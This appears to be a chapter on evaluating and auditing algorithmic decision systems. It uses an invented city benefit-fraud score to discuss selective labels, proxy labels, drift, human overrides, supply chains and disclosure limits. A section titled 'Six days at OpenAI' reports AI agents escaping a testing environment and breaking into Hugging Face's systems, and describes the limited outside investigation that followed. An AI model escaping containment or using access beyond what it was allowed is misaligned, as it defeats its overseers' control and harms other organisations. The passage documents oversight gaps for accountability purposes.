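Medical researchers have long studied this problem as verification bias. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, so they learn who was ill only among those patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on this bias. Machine learning researchers usually call the problem selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip his hearing only if the judge releases him.

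Results are missing on only one side of the decision. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a small-loans company that wanted to test a model on its past applications. Where loan officers had lent and the model would have refused, the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. Where the officers had refused and the model would have lent, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The city lacks results for cases that scored below its threshold. It can find out what a threshold of 90 would have done by counting how many of the 200 confirmed frauds scored below 90, but it cannot find out what a threshold of 70 would have done.

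Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient officials are. An evaluator starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because the court knows how they all behaved. The evaluator then counts those the model ranks as riskiest as jailed, until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge. If fewer of the remaining defendants missed court than under the stricter judge, the model chose better. The method avoids guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it requires that both judges hear similar cases.

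Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges had a jailing rate 13 percentage points higher and reduced failures to appear in court (the paper's measure of "crime") by 18.7 per cent. By jailing people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

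The paper's best-known estimate, that an algorithm could cut crime by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, is less secure. The algorithm would have to release some defendants whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the behaviour of released defendants with similar-looking records. Their method assumes that the judges did not notice anything important that the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The researchers call this assumption strong, and report that the results look similar even under fairly extreme departures from it.

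The invented city cannot use either approach on its new data, because both need similar cases that one official would investigate and another would leave alone. The city removed that variation when it replaced its caseworkers' judgement with a threshold of 80, and a claim that scores 79 now has no chance of being investigated. Automation can therefore make a selection process more consistent but harder to evaluate. The old files might still support a comparison, if the city recorded which caseworker picked each claim and distributed the claims more or less at random.

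### What a trial or an assumption can add

A randomised trial can answer a narrower question without checking unflagged claims. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compare people deciding with and without an algorithm's help. In the city, such a trial might split the claims at random into two halves of 10,000. One team of caseworkers sees the scores and the other does not, and each team investigates 500 claims. The first team finds 100 frauds and the second finds 70.

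The team with the scores found 100 frauds, and the team without them found 70. Nobody knows how much fraud there is in either half, but the random split makes the two amounts about equal, so the team with the scores must have missed about 30 fewer frauds. The city now knows that the scores help, but it still doesn't know recall, the share of all frauds that a team finds, because each half could contain 100 frauds or 1,000.

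The calculation assumes that a finding depends only on whether someone investigates the claim, not on how they chose it. If caseworkers search harder when they see a high score, the comparison fails. The comparison also applies only to the two arrangements the city tried. Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only a range for a model deciding alone. In D'Amour's lending example, the width of the range depends on how many applicants the officers turned down but the model would have accepted.

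Evaluators who can't run a trial have to assume something about the missing cases. Some lenders fill in the outcomes of rejected applicants with predictions from a model trained on accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls one version of this "reject inference by extrapolation", and notes that the data cannot determine a model's average error without some assumption about the missing cases. The method is reasonable if accepted and rejected applicants differ only in ways that the records show, but evaluators can't confirm that from the records alone.

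Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, makes the assumption explicit and adjustable. Suppose that, under the old practice, caseworkers investigated some claims with a particular profile and found fraud in 20 per cent of them. The evaluator picks a number Γ that limits how far the odds of fraud in the uninvestigated claims with that profile can differ from the odds in the investigated ones. If *p* is the fraud rate in the investigated claims, then the rate in the others lies between

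$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}$$

With Γ = 1, the two groups are alike and both expressions equal 20 per cent. With Γ = 2, the range is 11 to 33 per cent. More data of the same kind would make the 20 per cent figure more precise, but only a smaller Γ or checks on the uninvestigated claims would narrow the range. The evaluator has to justify Γ with knowledge from outside the data, and an honest report would show results for several values of Γ.

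Without any such limit, historical records may not even show which of two models is better. Mansouri gives an example in which a quarter of the outcomes are known and half of those are "yes". One model predicts "no" for everybody and the other predicts "yes" for everybody, so each is wrong in half of the known cases. If all the unknown outcomes are "no", the first model is wrong about 12.5 per cent of the population and the second about 87.5 per cent. If they are all "yes", the figures swap.

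Some conclusions hold even when outcomes are missing. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give conditions under which an evaluator can show that an existing algorithm is worse than it needs to be. They construct a replacement that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, and they warn that an operator that calculates accuracy from observed outcomes alone may file a figure that leaves out the cases that matter most.

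### When the label is a stand-in

The calculations so far have counted all 200 confirmed frauds as real, but the files record only what caseworkers concluded. The cleaner's file records fraud because a caseworker did not believe that the two payments were loans from her sister. If they were loans, the record is wrong, and the city will count her score of 83 as a success. If 40 of the 200 findings are mistaken, precision is 16 per cent, and the next model will be trained on the same mistakes. A successful appeal would correct the record, but some claimants may not appeal.

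Designers often have to train a model on a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they care about. A modeller at a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that the ministry wanted to predict reoffending but had data only on convictions. If police and courts are more likely to convict offenders of one race than of another, a model can predict convictions very well and still misjudge who offends. The ministry left race out of its models partly for this reason, although a foreign academic had asked why it was ignoring such a predictive variable. Leaving race out does not fix the proxy, and other fields may carry some of the same information.

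In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that helped select patients for extra care in the United States. Its designers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed this, because the problem was using cost to measure need.

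Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had a second measure of need, from records of the patients' illnesses. Without such a measure, the data would not reveal the bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that nobody can tell from observational data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It recommends consulting experts in the field, comparing the label with other proxies, or running a dedicated study. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which advises people who document health data, gives the use of cost to measure need as its example of a proxy label. It recommends that they record who chose each label and how they produced it.

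Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach treat the problem as one of measurement, borrowing from psychology and other social sciences. Need, risk and creditworthiness are constructs, meaning ideas that nobody can observe directly. A measure has construct validity if it captures the intended idea. One check is whether it agrees with other accepted measures of the same idea, and health costs failed this check as a measure of need. Such checks can expose a bad proxy, but they cannot prove that a proxy is accurate, because no perfect measure of need exists to compare it with.

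### Predictions that change what happens

A fraud flag can change what a claimant does, and so whether investigators find fraud. If the city writes to flagged claimants before opening their files, and half of those who under-reported their income correct it straight away, caseworkers might confirm 100 frauds instead of 200. Measured precision would then drop from 20 to 10 per cent, although the score flagged the same people. Conversely, a claimant who loses her benefit after a mistaken finding may take undeclared cash work to pay the rent, and the next investigation will then find a real fraud.

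Researchers call this performative prediction, because the prediction helps to determine the outcome. A police officer who led a project to predict where crimes would occur described a strong example to Veale and colleagues. The highest-risk predictions were right at first, but sending patrols to those places displaced the crime. In the first four weeks of the trial, "the probability of being correct just tanked". The team began updating the model every two to three weeks with data on where officers had gone and what they had done, and the predictions started to recover with the third update. It was unclear whether criminals were reacting to the patrols or the police had dealt with the easiest cases. This is one interviewee's account, without published figures, but it shows why a test on old data could not have predicted how the model would perform in use.

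Decisions can also change what gets recorded without changing what happens. The police modeller who predicted car accidents was also trying to predict human trafficking, but had very few reports of it. After an intelligence officer followed up a tip about car washes and found cases there, the model began to predict trafficking only at car washes. The force had, in the modeller's words, "produced models that tell us where car washes are". The city's forgotten anti-fraud drive could have skewed the records for one neighbourhood in the same way. If caseworkers go to that neighbourhood because of the score, they will find more fraud there than in places they never visit, and both the next training set and the next test will appear to confirm the score.

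### A different population next year

Precision depends on how common fraud is among the claimants as well as on the model. By the earlier estimate, 390 of the 20,000 claims are frauds, and the score catches 51 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 4.1 per cent of honest claimants. If the number of frauds halves and those two rates stay the same, the score flags about 100 frauds and 808 honest people. Its precision falls from 20 to 11 per cent, although the model is unchanged.

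The two rates can also change. If a large local employer switches its staff to irregular hours, thousands of honest claimants will start to report frequent income changes, as the cleaner does, and the system will score them as it scored her. A modeller at a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that changes in sentencing had a similar effect on models of reoffending, because they brought different kinds of people into prison. Using a model in a new place also changes the population. The head of analytics at one European tax agency worried that a large supplier was selling models trained in other countries to a poorer neighbouring country, which did not seem ready to pay for staff to adapt them.

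Software can monitor data for such changes, which engineers call distribution shift or drift. It can easily detect that the average number of income changes has doubled, but to find out whether income changes still indicate fraud, the city needs new investigations, including some of unflagged claims. Veale and colleagues describe drift detection in complicated settings as daunting in both theory and practice. The people who collect the data may not know that a model depends on it. If caseworkers start to record late appointments as missed ones, it may not occur to anyone to tell the firm.

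### Groups that the records leave out

To find out whether a score treats groups differently, an evaluator has to know who belongs to which group. Suppose the city knows from a survey that 4,000 of its 20,000 claimants were born abroad, but its claim files don't record country of birth. Anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 flagged claimants could be foreign-born. At one extreme, the score flags 25 per cent of foreign-born claimants and nobody else. At the other, it flags 6.25 per cent of claimants born in the country and none born abroad. The city knows whom it flagged, but it cannot tell where the true rates lie between these extremes.

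Zaccour and colleagues observe that fairness research often assumes auditors have data on characteristics such as race, an assumption that is much less realistic outside published benchmark datasets. This is partly because data protection law encourages organisations to hold and share as little personal data as they can. Zaccour and colleagues cite warnings that too much emphasis on minimising data can hide inequalities.

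Organisations also tend to confuse keeping a characteristic out of the model with keeping it out of the evaluation. Several of the tax officials whom Veale and colleagues interviewed were careful to keep sensitive characteristics out of their models. One modelling lead kept an informal list of variables, including age and location, that the agency's models did not use even where the law allowed it. That may be sensible, but it does not show that the scores affect old and young people equally. A firm working for a police department had the data it needed to build its model both with and without the sensitive variables. It compared how well the two versions predicted and let the department choose between them.

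Even if the city added country of birth to its files, it could compare only some of the error rates. It would know the score's precision for each group. To compare recall, it would need random checks on unflagged claims from both groups, and those checks might find too few frauds in the smaller group for a useful estimate.

### Staff who follow or override the score

The cleaner lost her benefit because of a score of 83 and a caseworker who did not believe her. The accuracy of the score alone says little about how often this combination goes wrong. Imagine that somebody could establish for certain that 200 of the 1,000 flagged claimants had committed fraud, and that the same 1,000 files went to two different teams:

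| | Sceptical team | Deferential team |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits stopped | 250 | 400 |
| Of these, real frauds | 180 | 195 |
| Honest claimants who lose their benefit | 70 | 205 |
| Real frauds let go | 20 | 5 |

The model has a precision of 20 per cent in both columns, but 72 per cent of the decisions to stop a benefit are right with the first team and 49 per cent with the second. An evaluation of the model alone would not measure this difference, which matters more to claimants than the model's weights.

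Staff follow scores more closely in some jobs than in others. The former head of one national predictive-policing strategy told Veale and colleagues that motorcycle police were happy to be sent from one high-risk spot to the next, while helicopter pilots resented being told where to fly. A modeller at a justice ministry found that staff sometimes used a model's output only when it matched their intuition.

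There is also evidence that a recommendation itself changes decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. A fraud score of 83 might likewise protect caseworkers from blame for being tough on a claimant.

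Whether staff should override a score depends on what they know. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, ask whether overrides bring in useful private information or reintroduce bias and error. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs of error in New York. They trained a second model to predict judges' decisions, and releasing defendants in the order this model suggested gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The judges' departures from their usual patterns seem to have been mostly noise. The finding may not carry over to benefits. A caseworker who has read six months of bank statements has evidence that the fraud score was not based on, so the caseworker's override should be worth more than one based on a defendant's manner in court.

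Staff also produce the findings used to test the system. A caseworker who knows that a claim scored 95 may keep searching until they find a problem, which then counts as evidence that the score works. The analytics lead at one tax agency tried to prevent a similar effect. The agency told its auditors what kind of business it was looking for and what problem it expected, but withheld the individual business's risk profile so that it wouldn't steer their investigation. This makes the findings a more trustworthy test of the model, but it also leaves auditors less able to explain to a business why it was chosen.

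### What more money could settle

The recall of the fraud score is unknown because nobody has paid for the investigations needed to measure it. An investigation can usually establish whether any given one of the 19,000 claimants has misreported income. In bail cases, however, no investigation can establish how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. A court could learn how such defendants behave in general only by releasing some of them, which may be unacceptable if the predicted crime is violent.

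For the city, the obstacle is that random checks of unflagged claims find few frauds. Five hundred of them take up half of its annual capacity and find about five frauds, whereas the same effort spent on flagged claims would find about 100. A manager judged by the number of confirmed frauds therefore has a reason not to run the random checks. The city would miss fewer frauds if it made room for these checks by skipping only the flagged claims with the lowest scores. It could also select the claims that would be most informative to check. Mansouri tested one such method on loan records with known repayments by hiding some of the outcomes and then recovering the most informative ones. Recovering about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty about the model's larger errors, whereas recovering the same number at random removed 16 per cent. The method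 relies on an assumed value of Γ, so a city that distrusts such assumptions would still want some random checks.

Delay can make an error rate impossible to measure. A bank may no longer have the statements from six years ago, the claimant may have moved away, and the caseworker who could have explained a note in the file may have retired. If the tribunal wants to know the recall of the score in its first year, it may have no way to find out, although a few hundred investigations would have been enough at the time.

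Spending more helps less with some of the other gaps. The city can send warning letters to a random half of flagged claimants and measure the letters' average effect, but it can't know what any one claimant who got a letter would have done without it. It can measure this year's error rate well and still be wrong about next year's. The city also can't determine by sampling whether an undeclared loan from a sister should count as fraud. The council or the courts have to decide that before anyone can count the score's mistakes.

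## Why full access is rare in practice

A real expert would rarely receive everything he asked for, as the tribunal's expert has so far. Sometimes the firm or the city would refuse, but often neither could provide everything even if it wanted to, because no single organisation has all the material.

### One score, five organisations

Suppose the firm brings out a new version of the fraud score. It replaces one of the 40 fields with a rating of financial stress, which it buys from a data broker, a company that collects records about people and resells them. For another field, it rents a large language model over the internet to read the caseworkers' notes and rate how evasive each claimant sounds. A software contractor, called an integrator, connects the score to the city's benefits system. Five organisations now hold parts of one system:

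| Organisation | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data broker | The original records and the rules for matching them to people | Any idea of how the city uses the rating |
| Language-model provider | That model's weights and training data | The results of the city's investigations |
| Firm | The score's weights and the 4,000 training files | The broker's sources, the language model's weights, and news of what happens to claimants after scoring |
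| Integrator | The code that moves data between systems, and its logs | The reasons for the model's design |
| City | The claims, the caseworkers' notes and the appeal results | The score's weights and code |

Suppose the broker has confused the cleaner with a woman of the same name who has unpaid debts. The model uses the rating as it was trained to, the integrator's software delivers the score on time, and the caseworker sees 83. The broker has the records that would expose the mistake, but it doesn't know that anyone's benefit depends on them. The cleaner could say that the debts aren't hers if she knew the rating existed.

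Sometimes a system goes wrong even though no single organisation has made a mistake. The broker might write 99 when it knows nothing about a person, while the integrator's software reduces every value above 10 to 10, the top of the scale. Either practice is harmless alone, but together they give everyone without a credit history the highest stress rating. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes such risks, which arise when several suppliers' technologies interact and may not appear until the customer uses the system. It adds that suppliers may be unaware of the risks they create, and that they don't pass on what they do know, most likely because of commercial confidentiality.

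Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what an organisation can see along such a chain. The firm can see the broker, for instance, but perhaps not the companies that sold the broker its records. Those companies may have collected the records for a quite different purpose. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's example of pharmacies' prescription records going to insurance companies for predicting health risks. Somebody has to reinterpret such data for the new purpose, which de Laat considers a precarious task.

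An outsider can't easily look up who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents, using a language model to extract the relationships they describe. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. It is most complete around the 36 large model providers it started from and can't include private deals, so it is likely to miss links such as a small vendor's contract with a data broker.

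The firm designed the score, but like an outsider, it has only black-box access to the rented language model that produces this one field. It also does not control everything the model receives. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a model gets along with a user's text. Each organisation in the chain can add its own, often without knowing what the others have added. If the model rates the cleaner as highly evasive, the firm may be unable to tell whether its own instructions, the provider's or the integrator's affected the rating. The provider may also replace the model with a newer version, and an expert who arrives a year later may find that nobody can run the old one.

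### What a city gets for its money

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. Five of the cities could not build such systems themselves, so they depended on what vendors told them. Vendors frequently cited intellectual property to withhold basic information, and often denied access to model weights and training data. Some would not give accuracy figures for separate demographic groups, or say whether they would train their models on the city's data. One city bought a gunshot detection system from a vendor that supplied neither performance evaluations nor guidance on how to assess it, so the staff had to invent their own measures.

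Cities also had to commit too early, because they could not use a vendor's system until they had signed a contract. They often did not renegotiate it afterwards, and several employees regretted the terms once the system had caused harm. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to at most five support calls.

Some buyers did have leverage. An IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, worked in a city that requires an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused to buy. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

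Even when a vendor answers questions frankly, the answers can be hard to evaluate. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, but had no way to judge whether the answers were good. Vendors tested their systems on their own private datasets, so the department could not compare their figures.

Many systems never reach a reviewer. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI without a formal tender. An employee pays with a government purchasing card, signs up for a free service, accepts a donation or joins another government's contract. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses. An evaluator who asks a city for a list of its automated decision systems may therefore get an incomplete one, even from officials acting in good faith. Interviews with nineteen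 people, recruited through personal contacts and mostly in large cities, cannot establish how common all this is across the United States, and Johnson and colleagues did not interview vendors. The interviews are better evidence of how a city comes not to know which systems it has.

In an earlier set of 27 public-sector interviews, by contrast, the interviewees did not raise trade secrecy as a problem. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) draws on these interviews, which Veale and two colleagues later reported at greater length. None of the interviewees worked on American projects. Many of their agencies had built their own models, or had paid consultants for their time and kept the rights. The British and Dutch prison systems published the weights of their models for predicting reoffending. Vendor secrecy therefore depends partly on how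 governments choose to buy their models. But an agency cannot keep the rights to a model it only rents, and the interviews took place in 2016, before agencies could easily rent a large language model.

When a government agency buys a system, the public may also be able to find out less about it. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but only those that an agency "controls". The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that the vendor of a licensed system often keeps control of the source code, so the Act doesn't cover it. The same limit applied after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, killing its crew. NASA received dozens of requests for records, but the Act didn't cover the records of the private contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle. Agencies sometimes also promise vendors not to treat an algorithm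 as an ordinary public record.

### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

An organisation that builds its system in-house doesn't depend on a vendor, but it can still lose the people who understand the system. Veale and colleagues found that public bodies constantly risk losing their few staff with quantitative training. Several interviewees were about to leave, or had just moved from another part of government where they had pioneered this kind of work. One police modeller's manager called the modeller "the single point of failure for the entire force".

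Another police modeller's story shows how knowledge about a model can be lost when such a person leaves. The force had a model to predict when it would need the most staff for missing-person cases. One woman called the police whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., then called again about half an hour later to say everything was fine. The model learned from these calls that children always go missing at 10 p.m., so the modeller removed her from the data by hand. If the modeller had left without recording this and a successor had retrained the model on the full records, the false pattern would have returned and nobody would have known why.

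This is the unwitting opacity described earlier. Handover notes help, but Veale and colleagues doubt that notes can capture the critical skills that led someone to notice the problem. Such skills can also fail to carry over when a system moves to a new place. A developer on a predictive-policing project said that the software spread to new precincts more easily than the working routines around it. In some precincts, the person who checked the maps before they went to the patrol planner was not quite qualified.

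### Trade secrets

Even when an organisation has what the expert wants, it may have reasons to refuse. Building on the legal scholars Pasquale and Tal Zarsky, De Laat argues that any demand for transparency must specify what an organisation should disclose and to whom. Most arguments for refusal are convincing only for some disclosures.

The firm has paid to prepare 4,000 files and train a model, but the result is only 4,201 numbers, which a rival could copy in a second. If anyone can get the numbers for free, fewer firms will pay to produce better ones. Patents offer some protection, but de Laat observes that companies usually prefer secrecy because machine learning moves so quickly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note that even people who can only submit queries can use a model's answers to work out some of its characteristics or to train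 a competing model.

The risk that rivals will copy a model is a good argument against publishing its weights. Rivals do use disclosure laws, and according to the Knight Institute, businesses now make the overwhelming majority of requests under the Freedom of Information Act. But that risk is a much weaker argument for refusing to tell the city how often the score is wrong about men and about women, because nobody can rebuild a model from two error rates. The firm may lose its next sale if the error rates are bad, but wanting to hide a defect is not the same as protecting a trade secret.

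To protect real secrets, de Laat proposes oversight boards that may inspect any algorithm but must keep what they learn confidential. Courts can similarly issue a protective order, which lets named lawyers and experts see the material but forbids them to share it or use it for anything else. Neither arrangement helps a rival, unless an expert also works for one. De Laat also considers the bolder argument that sellers of algorithms could prosper without secrecy, as makers of open-source software do, but he concedes that few companies are persuaded. The Knight Institute reports that technology companies have instead lobbied successfully for trade agreements that protect source code from disclosure.

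### Personal data

The training files describe the income, rent and missed appointments of 4,000 people whom the city once suspected of fraud. They gave the city this information to get help with their rent, and some had done nothing wrong. Publishing the files to make the system accountable would hurt the people accountability is supposed to protect. Removing the names would not be enough, because a neighbour who knows a claimant's rent and household size could probably identify the claimant's row. De Laat adds that data brokers would want the files.

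Published totals can also reveal individual scores. Suppose the city publishes the combined fraud score of the ten claimants in the cleaner's building, which is 500. She moves out, and the next month the total for the remaining nine, whose scores haven't changed, is 417. Anyone who knows she moved can subtract 417 from 500 to get her score, 83.

So there is a very strong case against publishing individual records, and even statistics need care when groups are small. But an auditor can work in a secure room, run the analysis on the city's own computers and take out only results that somebody has checked for such leaks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that EU regulators already handle personal data under principles of necessity and proportionality, so the law allows options between full publication and complete secrecy. De Laat would let oversight bodies demand whole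 databases from public or private organisations. Individuals could inspect their own entries, and privacy is no reason to stop the cleaner from doing so.

It also gives no reason to refuse the expert black-box access for tests with invented claims, which contain nobody's data. The exception is a model that has memorised some of its training examples. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders extracted training data through ordinary queries, so the firm would have to check for memorisation before giving the expert access.

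### Security

With a copy of the weights, a criminal could test false claims at home until one scored 79, and the city would have no record of the attempts. A leak of a large general-purpose model could do far more damage, because thieves could remove its safeguards and use it for other crimes, and the owner could never get the copy back. Each additional person with access is someone else an attacker can bribe or trick.

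This argument is most convincing for powerful general-purpose models and for systems such as airport screening, where one successful evasion could be a disaster. It is weak for systems like the Dutch fraud scorecard, which could help an attacker only by revealing the rules. The concern there is gaming, which calls for a different answer.

The owner can reduce the risk by giving an auditor the "de facto" white-box access described earlier, which does not let the auditor copy the model. The owner can also log what the auditor does and delay publication of any weakness until it is fixed. These steps take staff time and do not eliminate the risk. But the owner already trusts its own engineers and whoever runs its servers, so one more supervised person should add little risk.

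### Gaming the rules

Operators also fear that people who know the rules will get around them. A claimant with undeclared cash work may learn that frequent income changes raise his score. He might then stop reporting changes, which would lower his score and lead the city to pay him more, while caseworkers spend their time on honest people who never studied the rules. De Laat gives similar examples, such as a tax evader who stops making conspicuous donations to charity and a terrorist who no longer pays for plane tickets in cash. A police contractor whom Veale interviewed imagined a gang sending nine people through a passport application process to find loopholes that a tenth could reliably use.

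Publishing some fields does more harm than publishing others. If the city publishes that income changes raise the score, a claimant committing fraud can lower his score by not reporting them and continue the fraud. The cleaner might also stay silent out of fear, although she has to report her changes. A claimant who learns that missed appointments count against her may start turning up, which saves staff time even if the field then predicts fraud less well. De Laat finds the same effect in hotel rankings, where owners who know that guests rate cleanliness clean their rooms more thoroughly. And if the city gets a tenant's rent figure directly from the landlord, the tenant can't change it by misreporting.

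An operator could therefore publish the fields that nobody can fake and keep the others for auditors. De Laat also suggests building models only from fields that people cannot manipulate. However, the hardest things to fake include age and country of birth, and a model built on those may discriminate. De Laat adds that publishing such fields can stigmatise a whole group, and one of his remedies is to show these models only to oversight bodies. But people born abroad have a strong interest in knowing that the city counts their birthplace against them, and hiding this would protect the city from complaints at least as much as it would protect them from stigma. Fields that the city can verify with a third party, such as the rent, seem a better choice than fixed personal characteristics.

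De Laat mentions a more technical approach, in which designers treat evasion as a game and keep adjusting the model to their opponents' moves. In early results on spam filters, this worked only somewhat better than using fixed models. A city can also check some claims at random, since claimants can't predict which ones will be checked.

Operators have little evidence that gaming is common. Veale found that most of his interviewees' concern was pre-emptive, not based on experience with working systems. The published prison models are weak evidence that disclosure need not ruin a model, though they are an easy case because prisoners can't edit their criminal records. Secrecy towards the public also gives no protection against a system's own staff, who are some of the people best placed to game it. At one tax agency, auditors in effect earned their own wages through the fraud they uncovered.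 The analytics lead worried that an auditor who had found a first case might wait for more to accumulate before acting.

### Auditors behind closed doors

De Laat recommends full transparency for oversight bodies, a report to each affected person on the decision made about them, and normally nothing further for the public. This would answer most of the objections, but it would leave the public dependent on experts whose work it can't check.

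The Knight Institute's essay criticises this kind of arrangement. Expert oversight may establish that a system followed its rules, but it gives the public no say in whether the rules are acceptable. The Freedom of Information Act has faults, but anyone can use it to request records. In the invented city, an auditor sworn to secrecy could examine the weights for a month and correctly report that the score finds overpaid claimants quite well. Residents might still object that the city never looks for people who receive too little, but only if they know what the score is for.

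The disagreement is easier to settle if the city considers each kind of information separately. It can give the weights and training files to a confidential auditor. It can publish the system's purpose, error rates, cost and suppliers' names, because none of the reasons for refusal applies strongly to them. The list of fields is a harder case, because people might game some of them.

### Who gets in

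*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) classifies auditors by the access they typically have. An organisation's own teams get white-box access, trusted third parties get grey-box access, and regulators get one or the other. Outside researchers, campaigners and ordinary users get black-box access. Because this is a classification rather than a count of published audits, it doesn't show what share of audits had each level of access. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it is discouraging for anyone who wants an independent opinion, because the auditors with the most access work for the organisation.

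Outsiders are unlikely to have even black-box access to a benefit score. Anyone can type questions into a chatbot, but the city has no page where a researcher can enter an invented claim and see the result. A claimant who submitted false claims to test the system could be investigated for fraud. The cleaner can see only one decision about herself, and not the score.

Laws that require audits don't always require an outside auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists seven laws and proposals from the EU, the United States and Canada. Only two, New York City's law on automated hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act, always require an independent auditor. The EU's AI Act requires one in some cases, and the others mostly leave the assessment to the organisation that uses the system. Even when an auditor is independent, the organisation may have chosen and paid them.

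### Six days at OpenAI

A recent case, though unrelated to decisions about citizens, shows that outsiders can get only limited access even when an incident is serious and the whole industry is following it. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

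Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate seven questions that both sides had agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

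The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. To cover them all in six eight-hour days, the researchers would each have had to read about 490 an hour, so they must have relied on searches, samples or software. The ban on queries was probably the more serious limit, because records can show what the agents did in July, but researchers would have to run the model again to find out whether a small change in the test would have stopped them.

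METR has since described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Retraining the model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears would be better still. A narrower inquiry can establish the basic facts sooner, so the six days can reasonably be defended as a first step.

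OpenAI has trade secrets to protect, and a model that has just helped to break into another company is a real security risk. These familiar reasons for refusing access would explain some of the terms. They support supervised access on OpenAI's own premises, where the researchers already were, but they do less to explain why the researchers could not ask the model any questions there. The breach also did not trigger a legal duty to report it. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that its narrow definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were taking part in an evaluation when they escaped.

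## What an evaluator can find at each level of access

An evaluator with very little access can sometimes prove a lot if they ask a question that their material can be used to answer. Even a table of totals for each group of people, the material that looks least useful, has changed the outcome of a national scandal.

### Totals for each group

For each group of claimants, the city can try to count frauds flagged, frauds missed, honest claimants flagged and honest claimants left alone. These four numbers form a confusion matrix, which anyone can use to calculate precision or error rates. The numbers for unflagged claims require random checks, but even without these checks, the city can count how many people it flagged in each group.

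Dozens of Dutch parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the tax authority had pursued them over childcare benefit because of their foreign origin. They had no way to prove it. Their decision letters did not mention origin, and the courts examined the written grounds for each decision without asking why officials had checked that parent, much as the tribunal did with the cleaner. The Institute asked for data on everybody who received the benefit in 2014 or 2018. Its summary of the results, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, compares how often each procedure affected people of foreign and of Dutch origin:

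| Procedure | Ratio in 2014 | Ratio in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection because of a high benefit amount | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Fraud investigations aimed at childcare providers | 16.10 | Discontinued |
| The label "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |

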